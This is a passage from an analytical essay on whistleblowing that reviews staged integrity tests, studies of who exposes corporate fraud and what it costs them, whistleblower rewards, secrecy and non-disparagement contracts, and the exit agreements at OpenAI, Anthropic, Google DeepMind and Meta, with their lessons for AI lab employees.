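Klockars and colleagues asked officers for their opinions because few would answer truthfully about their own corruption. They were also more interested in agencies than in individuals, and found that agencies differed widely in how willing their officers were to report. Such a survey is better suited to comparing agencies than to hiring, because officers can answer anonymously, which gives them less reason to fake, and errors in individual answers partly cancel out in an average. An AI lab could describe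 11 incidents to its staff, ranging from a skipped test to a false statement made to a regulator, and find out how serious an incident would have to be before they would report it. The answers would still be stated intentions, and the survey of officers didn't check whether they later reported as they said they would.

A staged integrity test avoids that weakness by observing conduct. In the simplest version, someone hands a police officer a wallet full of cash and claims to have found it in the street. When journalists tried this in Miami in 1974, nine of 31 officers kept the money. In 2001 ABC News repeated the test with 40 officers in New York and Los Angeles, and all 40 handed the wallet in. With a sample of 40, however, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%.

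Police forces run such tests themselves, and New York expanded its programme after the Mollen Commission, an official inquiry, exposed serious police corruption there in 1994. Failure rates depend heavily on whom a force tests. If it targets officers it already suspects, many will fail, but the failure rate will reveal little about the rest of the force. Random tests can measure the whole force but catch few people for the money they cost.

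Keeping a wallet, though, is theft rather than a failure to report. In a test closer to whistleblowing, an investigator posing as a member of the public complains about an officer to see whether the officer on duty records the complaint. Even this test doesn't require the officer on duty to raise a concern unprompted, as a whistleblower must.

Critics object that staged tests deceive people who have done nothing wrong and make colleagues suspicious of one another. They also warn of entrapment, because a large enough temptation may produce a crime that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Police forces reply that officers' unusual power over the public justifies extra scrutiny. That argument has some force for people who build dangerous technology, but it doesn't show that a staged test would work at a lab.

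### What a staged test at an AI lab would require

At a lab, the equivalent of the wallet would be a false sign of danger, such as a planted record suggesting that a model had helped with a cyberattack during an evaluation and that a manager had deleted the result. The engineers who found it would be experts with access to the model, and many would start by rerunning the evaluation, so the organisers would have to falsify the lab's own safety data to keep up the deception.

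A staged test could make a real report less likely. Once people learned about the test, they might mistake the next alarming result for another drill. Witnesses already tend to explain away what disturbs them, and the test would give them a new and reasonable excuse. This is a stronger objection than the hurt feelings a test might cause.

The organisers would also have to decide what counts as failing. An engineer who spends two weeks checking a result before she tells anyone may be careful or may be avoiding the problem. Even with a clear deadline, a single test would be an unreliable measure of an individual. Someone who reports 80% of the dangers she sees would fail one test in five, and someone who reports 40% would pass two in five. To estimate the rate for a whole lab to within ten percentage points, the organisers would need about 100 independent tests, and news of the programme would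 probably spread long before they had run that many.

Testing external reports would be worse still. The organisers would have to deceive a regulator or a journalist, or intercept the report on its way. If the company ran the test, it would also learn which employees were willing to go outside. A manager who wanted to get rid of likely whistleblowers could hardly ask for a better list. (OpenAI's exit agreement, though nobody designed it as a test, had a similar effect, since it revealed which departing employees would risk their equity to stay free to speak.)

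A secret test that affects people's careers would therefore be hard to make fair. A lab could avoid most of the objections by testing the reporting channel instead of the employees. Staff and directors would agree in advance to occasional drills, as many companies do with fake phishing emails. An outside body would submit a realistic but invented concern through the lab's hotline and record who read it, how many days it took to reach the board and whether anyone tried to identify the sender. Nobody would need to falsify safety data, because the people handling the report could learn the truth before they acted on it. Although such a drill can't predict who will report a danger, it can show employees whether a report would reach anyone with the power to act. In Gallup's survey, having such a channel was associated with a greater readiness to speak up than any personality test has yet predicted.

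## Field studies of money, retaliation and secrecy contracts

In the laboratory, Butler and colleagues could offer students $5 for reporting a crime. The stakes are higher outside it, where people have lost careers by exposing fraud and a few have collected tens of millions of dollars. Researchers can study these cases through court files, news archives and regulators' records, which cover far more people than any AI lab employs.

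### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits and left out those that judges dismissed or the parties settled for less than $3 million, since many of these were probably frivolous. For each remaining case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first brought the fraud to light. They did not always credit the person the press called the whistleblower. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the insider who became associated with the scandal.

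The companies' own managers or boards revealed 64 of the frauds, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. Other people exposed the remaining 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) | 22 | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% |
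| Media | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11% |

Employees exposed 26 of the 216 frauds, more than any other group but only 12% of the total. Dyck and colleagues think that few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing, so in most cases the employees who knew were not the first to make the fraud public. These figures don't give a reporting rate, because nobody counted the employees who stayed silent, and the study leaves out frauds that were never discovered and frauds that a company stopped early because someone told a manager.

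### What whistleblowers lose

Dyck and colleagues could name 17 of the employees. Of these, 14 (82%) said their employers had dismissed them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties. More than a third of all the employee whistleblowers hid their identity. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, came across misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. His co-workers shunned him, and he later said he wouldn't blow the whistle again.

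The 82% is much higher than the share of reporters who perceive retaliation in ECI's surveys, partly because these employees exposed large frauds in public, while most people in a survey have told a manager about something smaller. With only 17 people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 96%. Five of the 17 sued for wrongful dismissal, so the order of events is unclear, and some may have reported because they had already lost their jobs.

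A much larger study found a similar rate of retaliation but milder consequences afterwards. For *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) read the complaints of 897 employees who had raised a problem inside the company before suing under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15–30% of what the government recovers. By the employees' account, the company ignored 60% of the allegations, tried to cover up 10% and opened an investigation into 6%. It dismissed 37% of the employees and harassed 16%, and only about a fifth suffered no retaliation. People whose company fixed the problem had little reason to sue, so these figures describe internal reports that failed.

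Dey and colleagues then used a professional networking site to trace the careers of 89 whistleblowers, who took about a year on average to find new work. For 52% the next job was as good as the old one or better, for 10% it was worse, and 21% became self-employed. The site didn't give enough detail to judge the rest. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep an online profile, which would make the outcomes look better than they were.

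To measure lasting losses, Dey and colleagues matched 86 of the whistleblowers with coworkers of similar age and rank at the same companies and searched public records on both. They estimated each person's income from the median income of the neighbourhood where that person lived. By this measure, the whistleblowers' income was 7.3–8.6% lower over the following ten years, or about $5,500–6,500 a year. The true fall could be considerably larger, because a whistleblower whose pay halved but who stayed in her house would show no loss. The whistleblowers were also more likely to face court judgments and liens, especially in the first year, but no more likely to go bankrupt or divorce.

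### Rewards

Dyck and colleagues found signs that money encourages employees to report fraud. In health care, where the False Claims Act often applies because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds revealed by someone outside management, compared with 14% in other industries. These percentages come from small numbers of cases, about seven of 17 in health care and 19 of 135 elsewhere. Health care could also differ from other industries in other ways. Dyck and colleagues tested whether regulation or flatter hierarchies explained the gap, and found that neither did.

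Dey and colleagues had a better test, because three appeals courts changed whistleblowers' rewards in their regions at different times. In 1994 one court limited the government's power to block settlements between whistleblowers and companies. In 2002 another let whistleblowers claim more than the damages in their original complaint, and a third later allowed penalties far larger than the damages. Dey and colleagues compared 5,138 lawsuits filed in the affected and unaffected districts before and after each ruling. Larger rewards led to 6.9% more lawsuits.

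Critics of rewards fear that the extra claims will be weak ones from people hoping for a quick payout. Government lawyers should have dismissed such claims sooner, but the average investigation became 36.5% longer and a larger share of lawsuits ended in a settlement. Neither result is conclusive, because a heavier caseload can also lengthen investigations and the 1994 ruling made settlements easier whatever the quality of the claim. But investigations the government started without a whistleblower changed much less, which suggests that whistleblowers' claims had improved or at least not become weaker. Dyck and colleagues also found no excess of frivolous suits in health care.

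Dey and colleagues found no sign that rewards tempt employees to go straight to the authorities, which is another worry about them. They found no fall in the share of lawsuits that employees had first raised internally, and their margin of error rules out a drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points. Employees mostly told their supervisor or top management. They used hotlines only 2–4% of the time, though the study would not have captured complaints that a hotline resolved.

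The SEC runs a separate programme that pays 10–30% of the penalties it collects when a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists about 27,000 tips. Two people sent roughly 12,000 of them, which supports critics' warnings that such programmes attract useless tips, although an agency can learn to filter them out. The SEC also barred five people for repeatedly filing frivolous claims for awards.

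Whistleblowers who apply for an SEC award face poor odds. In fiscal 2025 the SEC paid just over $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275. A year earlier it had paid more than $255 million to 47 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), so the average award fell from about $5.4 million to $1.3 million. A few very large awards can dominate a year's total, so one bad year proves little. But the SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) reports that by August total payments were slightly ahead of the previous year's, while the average award had fallen to a record low.

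Rewards can also prevent misconduct, because managers know that any subordinate might profit from reporting them. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* describes research by Berger and Lee on F-scores, which use a company's accounts to estimate the risk of accounting fraud. After the SEC programme began, F-scores fell by up to 22% at companies that no state reward law had previously covered, though a lower score does not prove that there was less fraud.

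Legal protection without a reward has a weaker record. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees of listed companies more protection against dismissal for reporting fraud. Afterwards, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13%. Dyck and colleagues conclude that the protection had not encouraged employees to come forward, and suggest that keeping a job is little comfort to someone whose colleagues ostracise her or whose employer goes bankrupt. Part of the fall occurred because the same reforms raised the auditors' share from 6% to 24%, which lowered everyone else's. Excluding the auditors' cases, employees exposed 19% of frauds before the law and 17% after it, so the law made little visible difference.

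### Do rewards cover the losses?

Dey and colleagues estimate that a whistleblower could expect about $140,000. They multiply the share of lawsuits that settled (18.5%) by the average settlement ($3.8 million) and by a whistleblower's typical share (20%). This amount would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 20 years.

The average doesn't show how unequal the outcomes are. On these figures, fewer than one whistleblower in five receives about $760,000, and the others receive nothing but still bear the loss. Those who win wait about four years for the money, and the estimate doesn't subtract legal fees. Someone with savings might accept that gamble, but a nurse with a mortgage might reasonably refuse it even though it pays well on average.

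### When states narrowed secrecy contracts

Unlike rewards, secrecy contracts give people a reason not to speak. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) uses "NDA" for both confidentiality agreements and non-disparagement clauses, because employers often mix the two. NDAs bind about 57% of US workers, from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services.

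After the #MeToo movement exposed how NDAs had concealed sexual harassment, California and New Jersey in 2019 and Illinois in 2020 barred employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. Sockin and colleagues compared reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers, before and after these laws.

They compared industries as well as states, because something else might have changed in California at the same time as the law. Suppose that in industries with many NDAs, ratings fell by 0.30 stars in California and 0.10 in a state without such a law, a difference of 0.20. Suppose that in industries with few NDAs, the falls were 0.15 and 0.10, a difference of 0.05. The law should hardly affect industries with few NDAs, so the 0.05 probably reflects some other change in California, and the estimated effect of the law is the remaining 0.15.

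The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) summarises the published results. Average ratings fell by about 6% (from 3.5 stars to 3.3, for example), mostly at employers that already had low ratings. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. The section on a job's drawbacks grew 8% longer, while the section on its advantages stayed the same length. In the 2022 version, reviewers were 20% less likely to conceal details such as their job title, which suggests that they were less afraid of retaliation. Worse workplaces alone would have given people more to complain about but no reason to hide less.

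Sockin and colleagues attribute 20–30% of the effect to media attention to NDAs around the time the laws passed. The scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein had a similar but temporary effect without any change in the law. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, raise the related possibility that journalists were looking harder for information. Some of what looks like a legal effect may therefore fade once the public loses interest.

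An anonymous review is also very different from a report to a regulator. The evidence on reports to regulators is thinner but points in the same direction. Sockin and colleagues found more complaints to the federal agencies for workplace discrimination and safety, and *Building Human Capital* cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers rose substantially after the laws.

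The laws also had drawbacks. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) found that affected start-ups hired fewer women and raised less venture capital, apparently because the laws made harassment claims seem a greater legal risk. The same companies promoted more women and lost more male managers. An employer that can no longer silence complaints may try to avoid hiring people it expects to complain.

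### Why unenforceable terms still deter

A contract term can influence people even if no court would uphold it. The clearest evidence concerns non-compete clauses, which forbid a departing employee to join or start a competitor. Some states, including California, generally refuse to enforce them. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed American workers and found that those with a non-compete were less likely to move to a competitor, whether or not their state enforced such clauses. Workers in both kinds of state often named the clause as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer. Employers that use non-competes may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure, but if enforceability were what mattered, the pattern should have been much weaker in states where the clauses are void.

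Prescott and Starr later found that many workers thought their non-compete was enforceable when it wasn't. Telling them the truth changed their beliefs and made them more willing to consider working for a competitor, but some still took the clause into account.

That reluctance can be rational. Suppose a former employee wants to publicly criticize her company and sees a 10% chance that it will sue. Defending herself would cost $200,000, and she thinks she would have a 50% chance of losing and owing another $1 million. Her expected loss is $70,000. If she learns that the clause is void, she no longer fears owing the $1 million, but the expected cost of defending herself is still $20,000. A written promise from the company not to sue would remove most of that cost. New Jersey's law instead makes an employer that tries to enforce a forbidden term pay the other side's legal fees.

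Employers seldom need to go to court. Sockin and colleagues quote an employment attorney who advises companies to send a "strong letter" with a copy of the agreement, which may be enough to get a bad review taken down. They also describe a woman who spoke on a podcast about racism at a technology company, then remembered her NDA and asked the host to delete the episode. More than 100 employers have sued Glassdoor to learn who wrote reviews. Most failed, but reviewers may hear about the lawsuits without learning how they ended. Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) reports that survivors of harassment and assault who had agreed to stay silent described isolation, trouble finding work and fear of enforcement.

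Non-competes are an imperfect guide to NDAs, because courts have historically been more willing to enforce NDAs. Someone who fears a lawsuit over an NDA is therefore more likely to be right than someone who fears one over a non-compete.

### What carries over to AI labs

Dyck and colleagues found that employees expose fraud because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for it. This should apply even more strongly to AI labs. In the study's sample, people other than employees still exposed five of every six frauds that came to light from outside management. Short sellers and analysts exposed 28%, but they need published accounts and traded shares, and an unlisted lab offers little of either. Even a listed lab's accounts wouldn't show that a model had failed a safety test. If employees stay silent about such a test, fewer people are left to discover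 it.

The findings on careers are harder to apply to AI labs. AI researchers are in demand, so a dismissed researcher should spend less than a year out of work. But 42% of the whistleblowers Dey and colleagues traced eventually changed industry, and a specialist in training the largest models has only a handful of possible employers, whose managers often know one another. Senior people may also lose more. None of the six whistleblowers from upper management in the sample moved to a job as good as the one they left, though three became self-employed. Six people are far too few to establish a pattern.

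Rewards of the usual size would probably not persuade lab staff to report. At the success rate and whistleblower's share that Dey and colleagues use, the average settlement would have to be about $27 million, seven times the actual average, to cover the $1 million expected loss of equity in the engineer's example. Dey and colleagues also suspect that the rewards are too small for upper management. If a reward depends on a fine, someone who reports a danger that breaks no law gets nothing.

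Fear of unenforceable terms probably carries over to AI labs, though for somewhat different reasons. A researcher with millions in shares can pay a lawyer to tell her which terms are void, so ignorance should matter less than it does for a shop assistant. But she also has more to lose if the company sues. And a company that decides who may sell shares can punish her without going to court, as OpenAI threatened to do in its exit documents.

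The state laws would protect her only in part, because they cover statements about unlawful conduct and a rushed safety test may be legal. A law that also covered lawful dangers might add more to what regulators and the public know than to what researchers tell each other privately. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* points out that employees under an NDA probably still talk privately. AI researchers share houses and group chats with former colleagues, so those at rival labs may hear about a problem within days.

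## Non-disparagement clauses at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI kept its exit agreement secret until May 2024, when Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, described a copy she had seen. Vox published the paperwork a few days later, so more is public about OpenAI's clause than about any other AI lab's. Of the four companies, only Meta is known to have enforced its clause.

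### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

OpenAI handled staff equity through a holding company. Under its incorporation documents, former employees who didn't sign a general release within 60 days would lose their vested equity. If OpenAI dismissed employees, it could reduce their vested holdings to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". It also had complete discretion over who could take part in tender offers.

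As far as press reports show, the only warning OpenAI staff got when they joined was a line in the employment contract about signing a general release when they left. OpenAI showed them the release itself only when they left, and it contained much more than the ordinary promise not to sue that a new employee could reasonably have expected.

| Part of the agreement | What the employee promised |
|---|---|
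| General release | To give up legal claims against OpenAI |
| Non-disparagement | To make no disparaging statement to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" |
| Non-interference | Not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, founders, suppliers or investors |
| Secrecy | To keep the terms confidential "now and forever" |
| Liability | To answer for all damages OpenAI might incur if she broke these promises |

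The liability term had no upper limit. If she wrote a blog post that led a customer to cancel a $10 million contract, OpenAI could in principle claim the whole sum from her.

OpenAI offered only to let her keep equity she had already earned in return for her silence. Employers who want a departing employee's silence commonly offer severance pay. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

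The secrecy term weakened the bargaining position of everyone who left later. Someone who had persuaded OpenAI to drop a clause couldn't tell the next person that it was possible. Each employee therefore negotiated without knowing what others had obtained, while OpenAI knew how every earlier negotiation had gone.

OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to decide. Its termination letter allowed 60 days to sign a release, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the release itself had to be signed within seven. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another employee asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

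A week is very little time to find a lawyer, explain an unusual pay scheme and decide what to do about most of a family's savings. Vox found that most former employees gave in. The one who hired a lawyer did get OpenAI to change its approach, but the new papers threatened exclusion from tender offers instead.

### What OpenAI's leaders knew

OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

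The next day Altman acknowledged on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He wrote that he had not known about it but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The signatures are hard to reconcile with this account. Altman signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Kwon signed a termination letter that plainly told employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disparagement agreement. When Vox asked how the provisions could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologised for the distress they had caused but did not answer directly.

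AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes the Vox report as evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, knew about the provisions. The signatures don't quite prove that, because chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers, and Altman may not have read this one. It is harder to believe that Kwon didn't know, because his letter was so explicit.

OpenAI's claim that it never took anyone's equity is consistent with the evidence, but it is little evidence of how much pressure staff faced. If every departing employee signs the agreement, the company has no reason to cancel any equity, however serious its threat was. OpenAI's treatment of someone who refused would be better evidence. Kokotajlo refused, and he believed he had lost his equity until the press covered his case. Nobody outside the company can know what OpenAI would have done without the publicity.

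### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. He had come to believe that OpenAI was neglecting safety in its hurry to build more powerful models. He didn't mention the exit agreement at first.

On 11 May he confirmed in a comment that he had refused to sign it. According to AIWI, he said the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets later estimated its value at $1.7–2 million. By these figures, his family would have had roughly $300,000–350,000 left.

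Kokotajlo said he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, but "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet". He was also nervous about media attention. Most whistleblowers accept a loss to disclose something specific, but he was ready to lose most of his family's money just to keep the option of speaking. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining would still limit what he could say, because it covered what he had learned at work.

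Kokotajlo's comment spread widely on social media. Piper's article appeared on 17 May, and she later said that OpenAI contacted him within three hours. Altman promised the next day that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. He is now executive director of the AI Futures Project, a research organisation.

His refusal also mattered to other former employees. Those who had signed the agreement could not reveal its terms, but he was free to discuss it, and by saying publicly that he had refused to sign, he ended the secrecy for all of them.

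### How many people signed

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people signed or how many refused. The usual figure, "over 500", comes from a LessWrong post by the researcher Adam Scholl and others. They counted former staff rather than signatures, using an incomplete list they had compiled, and concluded that more than 500 of these people *may* have signed.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom AIWI quotes, believed that everyone had signed until Kokotajlo refused. That is probably close to the truth, but Scholl and his co-authors named three other former employees who were not bound, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger. Either they had refused to sign or OpenAI had never asked them to. The post identified only Kokotajlo as having received the agreement and turned it down.

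The refusal rate was very low. If all four refused and 500 others signed, it was 0.8%. The true rate may be higher, because the 500 include people who left when OpenAI was still purely a non-profit and had no equity to threaten, and OpenAI may not have asked all of them to sign. If it asked only 100 people, four refusals would make the rate 4%.

### The release letters and the list of canaries

Within a week of Piper's article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clauses they had signed, unless the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Piper thought this exception covered OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and probably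 the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI.

In the letters, OpenAI told some recipients that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, but told others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. One recipient pointed out that the agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, so the legal effect of an email was unclear. The practical risk was probably small, though, because suing someone after such a public promise would have been very embarrassing for OpenAI.

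When Scholl and his co-authors published their list, only five people had publicly reported being released from their non-disparagement agreements. They suspected that many others were still bound by OpenAI. They were especially worried about at least 12 former employees who now worked on AI policy and six who worked on safety evaluations, because these people might have to judge OpenAI while under a secret promise not to criticise it.

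They proposed "non-disparagement canaries", named after a method internet companies use to reveal secret government orders. A company posts a notice that it has never received such an order, and deletes the notice if one arrives. Similarly, former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI would say so publicly, and outsiders could be more suspicious of those who stayed silent.

This works only if most of the people who have been released take part. Suppose that 500 people signed and OpenAI released 450 of them. Before anyone announces their release, each person has a 10% chance of still being bound. If five of the 450 announce it, the chance for each of the remaining 495 is 10.1%, so readers of the list learn almost nothing about them. If half of the 450 announced it, the chance for those still silent would rise to 18%.

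Former employees also had innocent reasons not to announce their release. One realised that OpenAI had freed him from the promise not to criticise it but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret, so he couldn't announce his release without revealing the agreement. He wrote to OpenAI's human resources department for permission and got it, but someone less determined might have said nothing.

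Piper disagreed with the people who compiled the list. She had contacted about half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the release, and all had since been freed. People who had left before 2019 didn't reliably get a letter, but could get a release by asking. She argued that anyone OpenAI had left out would probably have contacted her anonymously. Her evidence came from people willing to talk to a journalist, but it is still better evidence than the silence of people who had several reasons not to speak.

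The authors also disagreed with Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, about how much the agreement forbade. They had read the non-interference term as banning anything that might damage OpenAI's business, including its valuation. Hilton thought it only stopped people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships, for example by poaching its suppliers or investors. He disclosed that he had a financial interest in the company and had himself been bound until recently. His reading fits the wording better, since the term mentions relationships with particular groups. The authors added his objection to their post and acknowledged that he might be right.

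Hilton's reading makes the agreement less extreme but doesn't change the non-disparagement term. A critic could still dispute whether a statement was "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". For example, a researcher who warns a legislator about a flawed safety test could say that she wants to have the test repeated rather than to disgrace the company. But she would have to argue this before a judge or an arbitrator, and she might prefer not to with her savings at risk.

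### Confidentiality and informal pressure

In a post that Fortune (2024) reproduces, Hilton wrote that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity".

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later led research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had also signed, but she recalled that the threat to her equity had never affected her decisions and that she had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. She had since sold her shares to avoid a conflict of interest. Insofar as the agreement influenced her, she said, it was because she wanted a reputation for keeping her promises, so that labs would trust her with confidential information.

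Barnes thought other things did more than non-disparagement clauses to discourage criticism of the labs. The most important was confidentiality, since almost anything interesting a researcher knows about a lab's safety is something she learned at work. The labs also have informal power. They can lose interest in a joint project with a critic, apply their confidentiality rules to her more strictly or make life harder for her friends who still work there. Many researchers also want to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

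Kokotajlo's case supports her on confidentiality. He never signed the non-disparagement agreement, yet when he and other insiders published an open letter in June 2024, they revealed few details. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from him in the accompanying news coverage, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer says one possible reason the insiders gave so little detail is the agreements that staff sign when they join.

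Abolishing non-disparagement clauses lets former employees who are still bound by confidentiality share their opinions of AI labs, but not many more facts. A former employee can argue in public that the company is reckless, but she can't disclose the test result that convinced her. Her listeners have to take her word for it, and the company can reply that she has offered no evidence.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

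In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that he was confident, based on private information, that Anthropic had asked at least one employee for a non-disparagement promise and required the employee to keep it secret. The allegation that Anthropic used clauses similar to OpenAI's attracted considerable attention because its founders had left OpenAI partly to put more emphasis on safety.

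Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied non-disparagement promises to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. According to AIWI, he wrote that Anthropic had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June, about two weeks after Piper's article, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

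McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Habryka disputed this. Neel Nanda, who had worked at Anthropic before joining Google DeepMind, said that his own agreement had explicitly forbidden him to reveal that it existed, and that Anthropic had since released him from it. Anthropic then clarified that it did not deny having offered secret agreements.

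Severance pay makes the arrangement less coercive than OpenAI's. Suppose two employees have each earned $500,000 in shares. One employer offers $100,000 in severance for a promise of silence, and the other threatens to take $100,000 of the shares. Refusing costs each employee $100,000, but the first keeps everything she earned and can treat the severance as a bonus she declined, while the second loses money she had counted on and may already have bought a house expecting to keep.

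The secrecy is harder to defend, because people who hear a former employee praise a lab's safety work need to know whether she was free to criticise it. This is true whether the lab paid for her silence or threatened her.

Anthropic promised not to enforce old agreements against people who raise concerns about safety. This gave less reassurance to former employees who wanted to criticise something else, such as the company's business practices. "Safety" is also vague enough that a cautious person might be unsure whether the promise covers her criticism.

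### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind in London in May 2023 and worked on using AI to save electricity. She came to oppose Google's military work, including cloud services for the Israeli government and a contract that let the US Defense Department use Google's AI for classified purposes. She wrote to her immediate colleagues, asked to discuss the Israeli contract in a team meeting and signed a petition to Google's chief executive, but the company did not change course. She resigned on 20 October 2026. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, emphasises that she objected to existing contracts rather than speculative dangers.

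Liguori criticised Google even though her employment contract forbade her to do so for the rest of her life. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared for Google to dismiss her, but that "being sued by Google is different".

Her resignation prompted colleagues in Britain to check their contracts, where they found similar clauses. The Washington Post reported on the dispute on 3 November, after reviewing a contract and interviewing two employees. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), dozens of employees joined an internal discussion, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. They feared it would lead researchers to censor themselves about risks the public should know about. Google has not disclosed how many people the clause binds.

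*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many Google employees had signed the non-disparagement clause as a condition of getting the job. Unlike OpenAI's staff, they therefore had a chance to read the clause and turn down the job before they owned any shares or had friends at the company. But new employees don't know what they might later want to criticise, and few people turn down a job at a famous laboratory over a clause late in the contract. Employees had to go back and check for the clause, which suggests that many had not noticed it or had forgotten it, and it went largely undiscussed without Google having to keep it secret.

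A Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise Google after they leave. Google has also removed the ban on criticism after employment from contracts for new staff. Employees want it to change the old contracts too, but it has not done so. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

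The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes an anonymous employee as saying, "If it’s not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." The clause may instead be left over from a template that nobody reviewed, which would explain why Google gave way so quickly. If Google never intends to use the clause, it would lose little by deleting it from the old contracts. A changed contract would protect former employees better than an executive's statement, because a future executive can take a different view. Until the contracts change, the clause may still deter people, as non-competes do in states where they are void.

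Google's promise also changes nothing for current staff. HR Grapevine's *Google gives departing AI staff up to a year's paid leave* (2025) reports that some people who leave DeepMind must wait up to 12 months before joining a competitor, while still receiving their salary. If they formally remain employees during that time, the promise may not protect them until the wait ends, and they would in any case be criticising a company that is still paying them.

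Google cannot stop former employees from selling their vested shares, as OpenAI could, because Google's shares trade on a stock exchange. A former employee's main risk is a lawsuit. Liguori took that risk, and within about two weeks Google gave up its claimed right to punish former staff for criticism. She told Ette Media that the limits employees imagine differ from "the real boundaries" (*'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'*, 2026).

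### Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

The actual limits set by a non-disparagement clause can also be close to what people imagine. Sarah Wynn-Williams, who had worked on public policy at Facebook, now Meta, signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause when she left in 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused the company's leaders of misconduct and criticised its dealings with China.

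Meta took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court. Just after the book appeared, an emergency arbitrator temporarily ordered her to stop promoting it and to make no more disparaging remarks about Meta. The order was based on the contract. Meta called the book false and defamatory, but the arbitrator did not decide whether it was accurate. Its accuracy may not matter under a non-disparagement clause, because true criticism can also breach one.

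The order did not bind the publisher, which had not signed the agreement and went on selling the book. The book became a bestseller, perhaps partly because of Meta's efforts against it. Wynn-Williams testified before a US Senate subcommittee the following month. Meta failed to keep her allegations from the public, but it limited what she could say in support of them.

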